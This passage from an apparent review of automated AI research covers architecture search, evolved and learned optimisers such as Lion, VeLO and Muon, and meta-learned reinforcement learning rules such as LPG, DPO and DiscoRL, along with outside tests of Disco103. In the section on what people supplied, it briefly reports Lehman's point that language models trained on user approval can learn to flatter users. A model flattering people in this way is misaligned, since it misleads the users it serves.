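| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| DARTS | gradients | 5 | 3.3 | 2.76% |
| Random search | random, shared weights | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.85% |
| Random search | random, early stopping | 9 | 2.2 | 3.03% |

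DARTS was slightly ahead of random search here. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS with a more careful final selection, its search also took 10 GPU-days, and the error was 2.78%. On the Penn Treebank, a small body of text for testing language models, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS reached 55.7. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A second run of random search reached only 56.5, so the difference between the methods was smaller than the difference between two runs of random search. A hand-designed LSTM did better than all of them, at 54.4. Other results in the field were hard to check, because none of the 12 recent conference papers that Li and Talwalkar examined supplied everything needed to reproduce its result exactly.

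*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods on five image data sets with the average random architecture, an easier baseline to beat than Li and Talwalkar's, which was the best of several hundred. The search did worse than this average in 13 of the 40 combinations. Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random architectures from DARTS's space. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so even a perfect search could have gained little. The training recipe mattered more, as tricks such as distorting the training pictures, training for longer and widening the network changed accuracy by over three points. When Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor space out of plain and oversized convolutions, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points.

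If almost any network in a space is good, most of the knowledge about what makes a good network is already in the space. People had chosen the operations, the cell structure and the layout, based on years of hand-designed image classifiers. This matters a great deal for Clune's first pillar, because the search automated the last and easiest part of the design. The search strategies still helped. Zoph and Le, and Real and colleagues, both beat random search in their own controlled tests when every candidate was trained separately. Searched networks were also small. As the table shows, AmoebaNet-B matched Shake-Shake with about a ninth of the parameters. But the record-setting classifiers of 2018 are weaker evidence for automatic design than they seemed at the time.

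### The Transformer

The largest change in architecture since then was the Transformer, which a team at Google designed by hand and published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the network draw directly on any earlier word in the text and weigh how relevant it is to the current one. A recurrent network instead has to carry everything it may need from the earlier text in one running summary.

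Zoph and Le had searched for better language-model architectures months before. Their search space held about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, of which the controller tried 15,000. It found a recurrent cell that cut the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 66.0 to 62.4. But every design in the space computed the next summary from the current word and the previous summary, so none could directly access a particular earlier word, and the search could not have found a Transformer with any amount of compute. Zoph and Le used a form of attention in their controller, to decide which layers of an image network to connect, but did not include it among the building blocks for the language networks.

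A larger space might have included it, but larger spaces contain a smaller share of good designs, so a search needs more compute to find them, as Zoph and Le saw when they added strides. Cheaper compute helps with that, but it doesn't help in choosing which building blocks to add.

Some architecture search now starts from a trained Transformer. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) used *Puzzle*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, to fit a language model to particular hardware. They started with Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Puzzle lets each layer use one of 6 versions of the attention part and one of 9 versions of the feed-forward part, which gives 54 options per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models. Most versions need less memory or computation than the original because they keep less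 information about earlier words, use a narrower feed-forward part, or leave a part out.

No search could test a meaningful fraction of these, so Puzzle trains each replacement part separately to imitate the part it would replace, which takes at most 15 × 80 = 1,200 small training jobs. It then scores each part by how well it stands in for the original. An optimisation program picks the combination with the best total score within limits on memory and speed, and a final round of training teaches the assembled parts to work together. The resulting models run 2.17 times as fast as the original, fit on a single NVIDIA H100 chip and keep 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. All the training used at most 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for the original.

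This is a useful result, and people would struggle to choose well by hand among 10¹³⁸ possible architectures. But Puzzle only trims a design that people made. Its options don't include a replacement for attention that could do more than attention does.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from school mathematics

Search has had more freedom with learning algorithms. The hand-made standard for comparison is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. One, m, averages recent gradients (g), so that the weight keeps moving in a consistent direction, which is known as momentum. The other, v, averages their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, AdamW's update is

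m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

θ ← θ − α · (m/√v + λ·θ)

where α is the step size and λ sets the strength of weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. Dividing by √v means that weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move at similar rates.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave evolution almost none of this. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set up the memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from each example. The programs could use 65 basic operations, roughly what people learn by the end of high school. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning, so a program that used gradient descent had to build the gradient from sums and products. The search started from empty programs.

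Random search worked well in architecture spaces but is impractical here, because working programs can be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. Finding one supplies about 40 bits of information, as much as Byrnes's hypothetical search with three-month training runs would gain in a year. Evolutionary search succeeded because the tasks were tiny, so each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A typical experiment used 100 to 1,000 cores for five days, enough to test between 90 billion and 4 trillion programs, including many repeats.

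Evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent. On simple tasks that involved sorting images into two classes, it then improved on that network by adding techniques researchers already knew, such as scaling gradients to a standard length and averaging the weights over time. The programs also adapted to the task. They evolved something like dropout, a standard method that adds noise to prevent memorising, when there was little data, and a step size that shrinks over time when training had to be quick.

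This is an impressive demonstration, and it counters the complaint that people always build the answer into the search space, but its practical value was small. The search used pictures shrunk to between 8 and 256 numbers each, and the programs it found beat a simple hand-designed network that was far from the best of 2020. It showed that search can rediscover some of the field's basic ideas from very little, at a scale small enough to test a program in a fraction of a millisecond.

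### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, gave up some of that freedom to get an optimiser people could use. They fixed the network and how gradients were calculated, started the search from AdamW and let evolution rewrite only the update rule, using 45 mathematical functions. Good programs are also too rare in this space to find by guessing, and the best of 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times the compute.

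Each test trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's AI chip. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 90% were equivalent to earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 had to be tested. The whole project took about 3,000 days of computing time on second-generation TPUs. That is small compared with the training runs it was meant to improve, which could occupy 512 much newer chips for days.

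The difficulty was finding programs that also worked on large networks. In many searches, scores on the small tasks kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall, which is the meta-overfitting described earlier. This happened early in half of the 50 searches that Chen and colleagues examined. They therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and kept those that still performed well.

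The winner, even after software had removed its redundant lines, was a strange piece of code. It contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine whose result had no effect, and an average with a weight larger than one. Its central lines, in the program's own variable names, amount to this:

m = 0.101·g + 0.899·v

v = 1.109·m − 0.109·g

update = m/√(m²)

The last line divides a number by its own size, so only its sign remains. Substituting the first line into the second gives v = 0.003·g + 0.997·v, which is an ordinary running average that changes slowly. Chen and colleagues dropped the other functions, rounded the constants and named the result Lion. Writing m for the one average it stores, Lion's rule is

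u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

θ ← θ − α · (u + λ·θ)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

For a weight with m = 0.2 and a gradient of −1, the sum is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, so u = 1 and the weight goes down by α, apart from weight decay. It would go down by the same amount if the sum were 80. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one number per weight instead of two. *Grams* (2024), which presents a hand-designed optimiser, attributes Lion's efficiency to this and to the simple sign operation.

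Chen and colleagues report that Lion needed up to five times less compute than AdamW to pre-train image classifiers and up to 2.3 times less for image generators. On language models it performed similarly or better and saved up to half the compute. They also report that its advantage was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text data sets, and that it shrank when training used small batches or heavily distorted images. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

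Lion is the best case here for the search method itself, because evolutionary search found a rule that random search and tuning did not. People still supplied the starting point and the tests, and made the resulting program readable. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, combined with Adam's scaling. That makes it less likely that Lion was a fluke. But the settings this second search found react unusually quickly to recent gradients, which may just suit the 500-step training runs used to test them.

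### VeLO

The optimisers described so far are formulas. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network as an optimiser. Their argument starts from the same history of learned features that Clune cites. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It* (2023) explains that, for each weight matrix in the network under training, an LSTM tracks the progress of learning and produces the settings for a second, tiny network. The tiny network calculates the change for each individual weight. The outer loop trained VeLO to reach a low training loss on a wide range of tasks, including image classifiers and small Transformers.

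VeLO users don't have to tune a step size, but they must specify the number of training steps in advance. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam, whose step size they tuned for each task. VeLO was more than four times as fast on half of the test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them.

Meta-training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months. According to *Celo2* (2026), that is about ten times the compute that went into GPT-3, and VeLO still failed on networks with more than 600 million parameters. If VeLO were four times as fast as Adam on every task, the formula from the previous section implies that it would break even once its users had a combined compute budget of about 13 GPT-3 runs. But they would have to spend that budget on networks of under 600 million parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. What the outer loop learned on small networks did not hold for large ones, and Clune's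 compute argument depends on that kind of transfer.

### What developers use now

*Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimisers used to train the 28 highest-scoring language models on one widely used index. Every disclosed optimiser is a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and none is Lion or VeLO. Some developers don't disclose their optimiser, so a few could be using a discovered rule.

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon, another hand-made rule, in 2024. People arrived at it by thinking about what a weight matrix does to its input, which it stretches by different amounts in different directions. AdamW ignores this structure and treats the matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon takes the matrix of averaged gradients and makes all its stretches roughly equal before updating the weights, so that a few strong directions can't dominate. For a matrix with a single entry, this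 leaves only the sign, so Muon does to whole matrices something like what Lion does to individual numbers.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits Muon with roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency in language-model pre-training, and notes that the developers of the Kimi K2 models use it. Such figures need some caution, because *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a benchmark of optimisers, found that careful tuning shrinks the speed-ups claimed for new optimisers. In the 2026 paper's fine-tuning experiments, Muon's best step size was about a third of AdamW's, and Muon got much worse above it, so tuning one optimiser and reusing its settings for the other can make the untuned one look bad. The speed-ups reported for Lion and VeLO may also be overstated, particularly where the comparison was with a version of Adam that had only its step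 size tuned.

Learned optimisers improved markedly in 2026. *Celo2* presents one that took only 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train, a tiny fraction of the compute used for VeLO. A normalisation step keeps its updates at a sensible size. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 stably, a task about a million times larger than the ones it had learned from, and it beat a well-tuned AdamW. The search used so little compute that even a small gain in training efficiency would save more than that almost immediately.

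Five months later, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved on this with a training method called ELO. The optimiser was meta-trained on four simple image tasks, using a network with one layer, 32 units wide. It beat a well-tuned AdamW on every larger task in the comparison and performed about as well as Muon on language models, with a lower loss at two model sizes. ELO also relies on human design, since it uses a hand-designed optimiser as an expert during meta-training. Muon was the best expert for the stronger version.

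These results weaken the case that learned optimisers can't work well beyond the tasks they were trained on. But they are recent and come from the methods' own developers. The largest test of ELO trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens. Llama-3.1-70B, Puzzle's starting point, has 54 times as many parameters and was trained on 1,500 times as many tokens, so its training run took roughly 80,000 times as much compute.

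## Can a machine discover better reinforcement learning rules?

Lion and VeLO change how gradients update a network, but people still write the loss that the gradients come from. In reinforcement learning, designing the loss is much of the difficulty, because the agent isn't given the correct actions to learn from. Researchers have spent decades inventing quantities for agents to predict and targets for them to learn from. Since 2020, some have tried to discover both automatically with an outer loop, and in 2025 a rule found this way beat the published hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games.

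### What a hand-made rule specifies

In Q-learning, a network predicts for each action how much discounted reward will follow it. Nobody knows the correct number, so the rule builds a target out of the next reward and the network's own later prediction:

target = reward + γ · (highest predicted value among the next actions)

where γ is the discount factor. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has a predicted value of 5, the target is 5.5. A network that had predicted 4 then moves its prediction up towards 5.5. Using one prediction to build the target for another is called bootstrapping. DQN, the system that made Q-learning work on Atari games in 2015, trains a deep network in this way.

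Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works on the policy, the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. The agent also predicts the value of each situation, and an action's advantage, A, is how much better it is than that prediction. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO then maximises

the smaller of r·A and clip(r)·A

where clip(r) keeps r within a narrow band, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. With an advantage of 2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 lifts the objective from 2 to 2.4. At r = 1.5 it is still 2.4, so the agent gains nothing by changing its behaviour further on the strength of one batch of experience.

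### Learning the predictions and the targets from toy tasks

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the outer loop decide both what to predict and how to use it. Their agent outputs a policy and, for each situation, a list y of 30 numbers that add up to one. Nobody specifies what y should mean. The update rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that runs backwards through the agent's last 20 steps. For each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and y before and after the step. It outputs a number π̂, which sets how strongly to raise or lower the action's probability, and a target ŷ for the prediction. The agent's weights θ then change in proportion to

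π̂ · (gradient of the log-probability of the action) − c · (gradient of the distance between y and ŷ)

where c is a constant. Because the LSTM runs backwards, both outputs can depend on what happened later. It never receives the screen or the list of available actions, so the same rule works in games that look nothing alike.

A meta-gradient trains the LSTM to raise the reward that agents collect after their updates. This is difficult because y has no effect on behaviour until the LSTM starts to use it, and y contains nothing useful until the LSTM has learned to set good targets. To stabilise training, Oh and colleagues added several penalties and automatic tuning of each agent's step size. They found training very unstable without them.

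LPG was trained on 15 toy environments. In most of them the agent collected objects on a small grid, and in the others its first move determined a reward that arrived only at the end. LPG outperformed A2C, a standard hand-made method, on most of these tasks. It also did much better than a variant that was given a hand-made value function and learned only how to change the policy. The outer loop had in effect learned a richer form of value function, encoded in y. Oh and colleagues found that a small network could recover the expected future reward from y almost as accurately as from a conventional value function. It could do so for several discount factors at once, which a single conventional value doesn't allow.

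LPG also trained agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games, although its outer loop had trained on no Atari games. It still scored lower than A2C on Atari overall, and people had to choose the step size for the new games. Results on Atari improved as Oh and colleagues added toy environments, and the delayed-reward tasks helped most. It remained unclear whether adding more toy environments would be enough or whether the outer loop needed harder tasks.

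### A search space with guarantees

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) gave the search much less freedom. PPO's objective is equivalent to r·A minus a penalty, called the drift, for changing the policy too much. In the example above, at r = 1.5, r·A is 3 and the drift is 0.6, which leaves 2.4. A theory called Mirror Learning covers every rule of this form whose drift is never negative and is zero, with zero slope, when the policy stays the same. Under such a rule, an agent that maximises the objective exactly at each step is guaranteed an expected reward that never falls and eventually reaches the best possible level. Real agents, however, only take a few gradient steps towards the maximum.

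Lu and colleagues used a small neural network to calculate the drift, and designed it so that the conditions hold for any weights. The network started close to PPO. They trained it with evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves the weights in the directions that scored well. To score each candidate, they trained an agent from scratch for 30 million steps to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The search ran for 672 generations of 32 candidates, or about 21,500 training runs. It took only two days on one machine with four GPUs because the simulator runs thousands of episodes in parallel.

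The resulting rule beat PPO on most of the simulated robots in the comparison, even though the search had used only one of them. Lu and colleagues then studied the network's output and wrote a formula with the same main features, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its drift is

max(0, x − 2·tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)·A, if A is zero or more

max(0, x − 0.6·tanh(x/0.6)), with x = A·log r, if A is negative

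The formula performed about as well as the network. It differs most from PPO on actions that seem bad. If an action has an advantage of −1 and its probability has already halved, PPO's objective is flat, so it doesn't change the probability further. DPO's objective has a slope of about 0.34 at that point, which pushes the probability back up, so the agent keeps trying an action that may only have been unlucky.

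Lu and colleagues also ran a search that started from random weights instead of PPO. It used 350 TPUs for two days and rediscovered a form of clipping, but only for actions with negative advantages, and the resulting rule performed much worse than the one found by starting from PPO. They think the search may have needed far more training. *AutoML-Zero* and Lion showed the same trade-off, in which a less constrained search needs more computation.

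### How DiscoRL works

LPG had plenty of freedom but didn't match the best hand-made rules, while DPO beat PPO but remained a close relative of it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) returned to LPG's approach with harder environments and far more computation. They published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, under the title *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The procedure is a loop:

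1. Many agents play at once, each in its own environment. At every step an agent outputs its policy π, a prediction y about the situation and a prediction z about each action. Nobody has assigned a meaning to y or z. The agent also outputs a conventional value for each action and a prediction of its own policy at the next step.
2. A neural network that all the agents share, the meta-network, runs backwards through a short stretch of play. From the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, it produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ.
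3. The agent takes a gradient step that moves its outputs towards those targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform and passes a meta-gradient back through 20 agent updates to adjust the meta-network.
5. From time to time, a new agent with random weights replaces an old one.

The meta-network also starts with random weights, so at first its targets teach the agents nothing. A summary by a reader of the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives the agent's loss in simplified form as

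L(θ) = average of [D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux]

L_aux covers the two conventional outputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the target is to choose left 80% of the time and right 20%, an agent that chooses each half the time has a divergence of 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence falls to about 0.09 if the agent chooses left 60% of the time, and to zero at 80%.

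Writing η for the meta-network's weights, the outer loop maximises

J(η) = average, over environments and agents, of the discounted reward that agents collect when they learn by rule η

and its gradient is approximately the average of

(change in θ for a small change in η) × (change in reward for a small change in θ)

This is the chain rule from the one-weight learner in the first section, where the two factors were 4 and −3.6. Here η and θ are both large sets of weights, and θ has changed 20 times. Stopping at 20 updates limits the memory the calculation needs and the risk that the meta-gradient explodes, but the meta-gradient then leaves out any benefit that appears more than 20 updates later.

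Replacing the agents partly makes up for this, because the rule has to work for beginners as well as for experienced agents. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) lists DiscoRL's agent lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. The longest matches a standard training run in Atari research, so the outer loop tested its rules on agents that trained for about as long as those people would later train with the rules.

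### What the rules achieved

Oh and colleagues found their first rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its interquartile mean (the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of the results) was 13.86. This was higher than the score of any published hand-made rule, including MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. Disco57 also took less time to run than MuZero.

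This comparison favours Disco57, because the outer loop tuned the rule on the same 57 games. The advantage is smaller than it looks, since researchers have also tuned hand-made rules on Atari for a decade, but performance in new environments is better evidence. With the rule unchanged, new agents trained with Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They were competitive on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. In NetHack, a very complicated dungeon game, their score would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that entrants could use.

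Oh and colleagues discovered a second rule, Disco103, by adding ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, for a total of 103 environments. Disco103 performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Agents trained with it reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle not used to discover either rule.

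The choice of environments matters a great deal, as well as their number. A rule that Oh and colleagues found on 57 grid worlds did much worse on Atari than Disco57, which was found on the same number of environments. An earlier project, *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), had tried to automate that choice for LPG.

DiscoRL gives mixed evidence on whether rules discovered at small scale work at larger scale. Its rules worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than the agents used to discover them, which supports Clune's argument. But a rule discovered in simple worlds did not work well in complicated ones. If that holds generally, researchers can save computation by using smaller agents but not by using much simpler environments.

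The discovered predictions differ from a value function. They tend to spike shortly before large rewards, and they contain information about how random the agent's policy will soon be. Changing later predictions changes the targets for earlier ones, so the meta-network developed its own form of bootstrapping. Nobody has yet worked out what each prediction represents.

### The cost, and what people supplied

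The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or some 34 billion across the 57 games. This is as much experience as three full-length training runs on each game. If the new rule halved the experience that later agents needed, the break-even formula from the second section implies that the search would recover the experience it used once its users had a combined budget of six such runs per game. This counts only steps of play, not the extra computation for meta-gradients.

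According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, finding Disco57 took 128 agents and 1,024 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs for 64 hours (about 66,000 core-hours), and Disco103 took 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours (about 123,000 core-hours). The larger figure equals about 170 months on one core, compared with 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO, although different generations of TPU aren't directly comparable. Most university groups couldn't afford this much compute, but it is a modest amount for a large AI company. These figures cover one discovery run each and exclude any failed attempts and the years of work between LPG and DiscoRL.

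People still designed much of the system. They chose the agent's architecture, the form of the loss, the meta-gradient method and the environments, with their human-designed rewards. They also gave each agent a conventional action-value function, with the usual bootstrapped targets, alongside the predictions y and z, which had no preset meaning. The outer loop discovered what goes into y and z and how to set the targets for them and for the policy.

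Joel Lehman, who wrote the commentary on the work in *Nature*, considers the search space the main conceptual advance. In his view, it is large enough to contain new rules, yet restricted and smooth enough to search. It also effectively excludes radically different kinds of reinforcement learning, and he thinks only new human insight could widen it to include them. Zoph and Le's architecture search could not have found a Transformer for much the same reason.

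Lehman also points out that some of the hardest problems, such as designing a reward that captures what people want, lie outside what the rule controls. Language models that learn from users' approval can learn to flatter them, and a better update rule would only make them learn this faster.

Lehman is more sceptical about the meta-gradient, because it makes many small adjustments to a single rule and never explores a variety of ideas. He doubts that it can keep producing innovations as a research community does. The point about variety seems right, but the objection to small steps is weaker, since gradient descent trains every large neural network that way and the results often surprise the people who run it. Lehman thinks machines will probably design more of the learning algorithms, but he doesn't think self-improvement without people is close. As alternatives to meta-gradients, he suggests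 evolution, which requires a lot of compute, and language models that write code, which he thinks most researchers now favour.

### Which kind of search works best?

Most papers on discovered rules compare them with hand-made ones, so they offer little guidance on which search method to use. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several search methods on the same problems: LPG, the drift function that led to DPO, and two learned optimisers. One optimiser is simple, and the other, OPEN, takes a dozen inputs for each weight.

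The first method trained a neural network as the rule, using a meta-gradient for LPG and evolution strategies for the rest. The second was distillation, in which another network learns to copy the first one's outputs on made-up inputs. Distillation needs no further interaction with the environments, and it sometimes improved the rule. The third was to replace the network with a readable formula that imitates it. This scaled poorly to rules with many inputs or a memory, so LPG and OPEN are hard cases. In the fourth, a language model proposed new rules as code, which took few trials if the model had a good existing algorithm to start from.

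Goldie and colleagues left out direct evolution of formulas, the method behind Lion, because of the compute it requires. Testing a reinforcement learning rule means training an agent in a simulator, and different programs are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Long test runs are less of an obstacle for systems that use language models, because they typically test tens of candidates rather than the tens of thousands tested in Lion's search.

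### Tests of Disco103 by other researchers

Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so others have been able to test it. Gaspard trained small networks for 4 million steps on six tasks, using the game's internal state as input instead of images. DQN had the higher average score on four tasks and Disco103 on two. In Breakout, DQN averaged 9.2 and Disco103 1.6, while in Q*bert Disco103 averaged 874 and DQN 409. These runs were far shorter than those used to find Disco103, and the agents were of a different kind, so they don't contradict the *Nature* results. But they show that the rule isn't a safe replacement for DQN in every setting. Gaspard also searched for a new rule using 16 randomly generated games and about 150 times less experience than Disco57 had. The resulting rule improved on its random starting point everywhere but scored below DQN on most games.

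In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined the memory that the meta-network carries from one update to the next. In Catch, where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, Disco103 learned well whether Luo divided the rewards by 1,000 or multiplied them by 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, Disco103 no longer learned well with the smaller rewards. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which people often do by hand.

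Luo also reversed the paddle's controls partway through training. Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN when the two agents stored different amounts of past experience to learn from, but DQN did slightly better when the amounts were equal. In an exploration test where the reward comes at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, Disco103 was no better than DQN or A2C at reliably finding distant rewards.

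The discovery environments each had a single learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with a partner that was learning at the same time, so the task changed as the partner did. In three simple multi-agent games, Disco103 scored lower than MAPPO, a hand-made version of PPO for teams, in all 24 pairs of runs. In a navigation task where two agents must reach separate goals, a Disco103 team's score rose by 1.07 in the first 131,000 steps. But when Luo and Li put the trained agent back with its original, untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than before training. The team's improvement had come from the partner's learning and from habits that worked only when the two trained agents played together.

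With eight times as much training, Disco103 averaged a higher score than MAPPO on this task, 1.83 against 1.74. However, its teams finished the task in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's. The score also rewards agents for getting close to their goals, and Disco103's teams often got close without finishing.

In another task, simulated flyers shelter each other from the wind. Disco103 learned steadily when its partner trained on their shared experience, but did badly when the partner trained on experience from a separate copy of the task. The gap grew as sheltering became more important. This suggests that the rule could cope with a changing partner, but in this task it depended on the partner adapting to it.

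Disco103's most favourable result came from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO's teams scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with, but its agents averaged only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103's agents averaged 10.0. MAPPO's agents had learned fixed routines and kept blocking cooks who didn't follow them. However, neither rule taught good general teamwork. Luo and Li found that both sets of agents had done better with the same unfamiliar partners before training. After training, MAPPO's agents scored 9.8 points lower and Disco103's about 3.4 points lower.

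## Can a trained network become a learning algorithm itself?

DiscoRL's outer loop produces a rule that changes an agent's weights. But a network can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by storing what it learns in its activations, as the LSTM of Hochreiter and colleagues did in 2001. The outer loop then trains a single network that is itself the learning algorithm, so there is no separate update rule to discover. Large language models also adapt to new tasks this way, so ordinary pretraining may already have produced what Clune proposed as his second pillar.

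### How fixed weights can learn

Binz and colleagues use the example of a biologist who measures three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best prediction is then

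(10/9 + total length so far/4) / (1/9 + number of insects so far/4)

This gives 10 cm before any measurement, then about 14.2, 13.3 and 13.8 cm after the first, second and third insects. The formula stays the same while the total and the count change, and those two numbers hold everything the biologist has learned about the species.

A recurrent network can also work like this, with its weights acting as the formula and its activations storing the total and the count. Binz and colleagues trained one on many simulated species, adjusting the weights so that the network assigned a higher probability to the next observed length. The formula above is an example of Bayesian inference, and a theorem from 1975 shows that no other prediction method does better on this measure, averaged over all species. Training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian inference. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed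 to get there, but in practice such networks often come close.

### Two slot machines

In reinforcement learning, the network must also choose actions that gather information. The simplest case is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues drew both probabilities at random at the start of each episode and kept them fixed for 100 pulls. If each win pays 1, choosing at random earns about 50 per episode, and always playing the better machine earns about 67.

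Their network was an LSTM with 48 units. At each step it received its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. The outer loop was A2C, the standard method that LPG was compared with. It adjusted the weights across 20,000 episodes to raise the reward, while the activations reset at the start of each episode.

Suppose the left machine has paid once in three pulls. If all payout probabilities were equally likely beforehand, its expected payout is now (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the untried right machine, so it makes sense to explore by trying the right one. Near the end of the episode, the network has little time to use new information, so it should exploit what it has found and stay with the machine that has the better record. A2C favours weights that produce this behaviour because they earn more over a whole episode, so nobody had to program it.

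Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new machines. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed strategies: UCB, which gives a bonus to machines it has rarely tried, and Thompson sampling, which picks each machine with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. It did worse than Gittins indices, which are proven optimal for this kind of problem. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because its results are averaged over only the best five of 100 settings.

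Duan, Schulman and colleagues published the same idea in the same month in *RL²* (2016). The name refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a fast one. With five machines and 100 pulls, their network earned 78.7 and the Gittins method 78.3. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins method 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as the original. The network could therefore hold a better algorithm than the outer loop had found, so a larger network wouldn't necessarily fix a poor result.

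They also tested RL² in small mazes with a first-person view, keeping the target in the same place for two episodes. In its successful attempts, the agent took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and other starting weights gave very different results.

### The new algorithm suits its training tasks

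A network trained by A2C can learn differently from A2C itself. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, one of ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which machine paid 5. An agent that tries the ten machines one after another can expect to earn 11 in five pulls. Starting with the eleventh machine earns slightly less on the first pull, on average, but raises the expected total to about 20.6. The trained network did this, while UCB and Thompson sampling could not use the clue. In a test where payout probabilities drifted, the network also adjusted how fast it learned, giving more weight to recent results when the drift was fast.

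This adaptation can make a network worse at other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of machines whose win probabilities always added up to one, so a loss on one machine raised the expected chance of winning on the other. These networks did very well on similar pairs but worse than normally trained networks when the machines were independent. The outer loop had built an assumption about the training tasks into the learning algorithm. Hand-made algorithms contain assumptions too, but people can usually identify them from the formula.

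### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

RL² and its relatives worked on small problems, and many researchers doubted that the approach would scale. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried it with a much larger network and far more tasks. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees in first person. The original XLand, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), built tasks by combining games, landscapes and other players. Version 2.0 adds rules, which may be hidden from the player, that turn objects into other objects.

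In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right two objects come together, and another destroys the necessary objects when the agent combines the wrong pair. The agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can try a combination and use the result to do better in the next trial.

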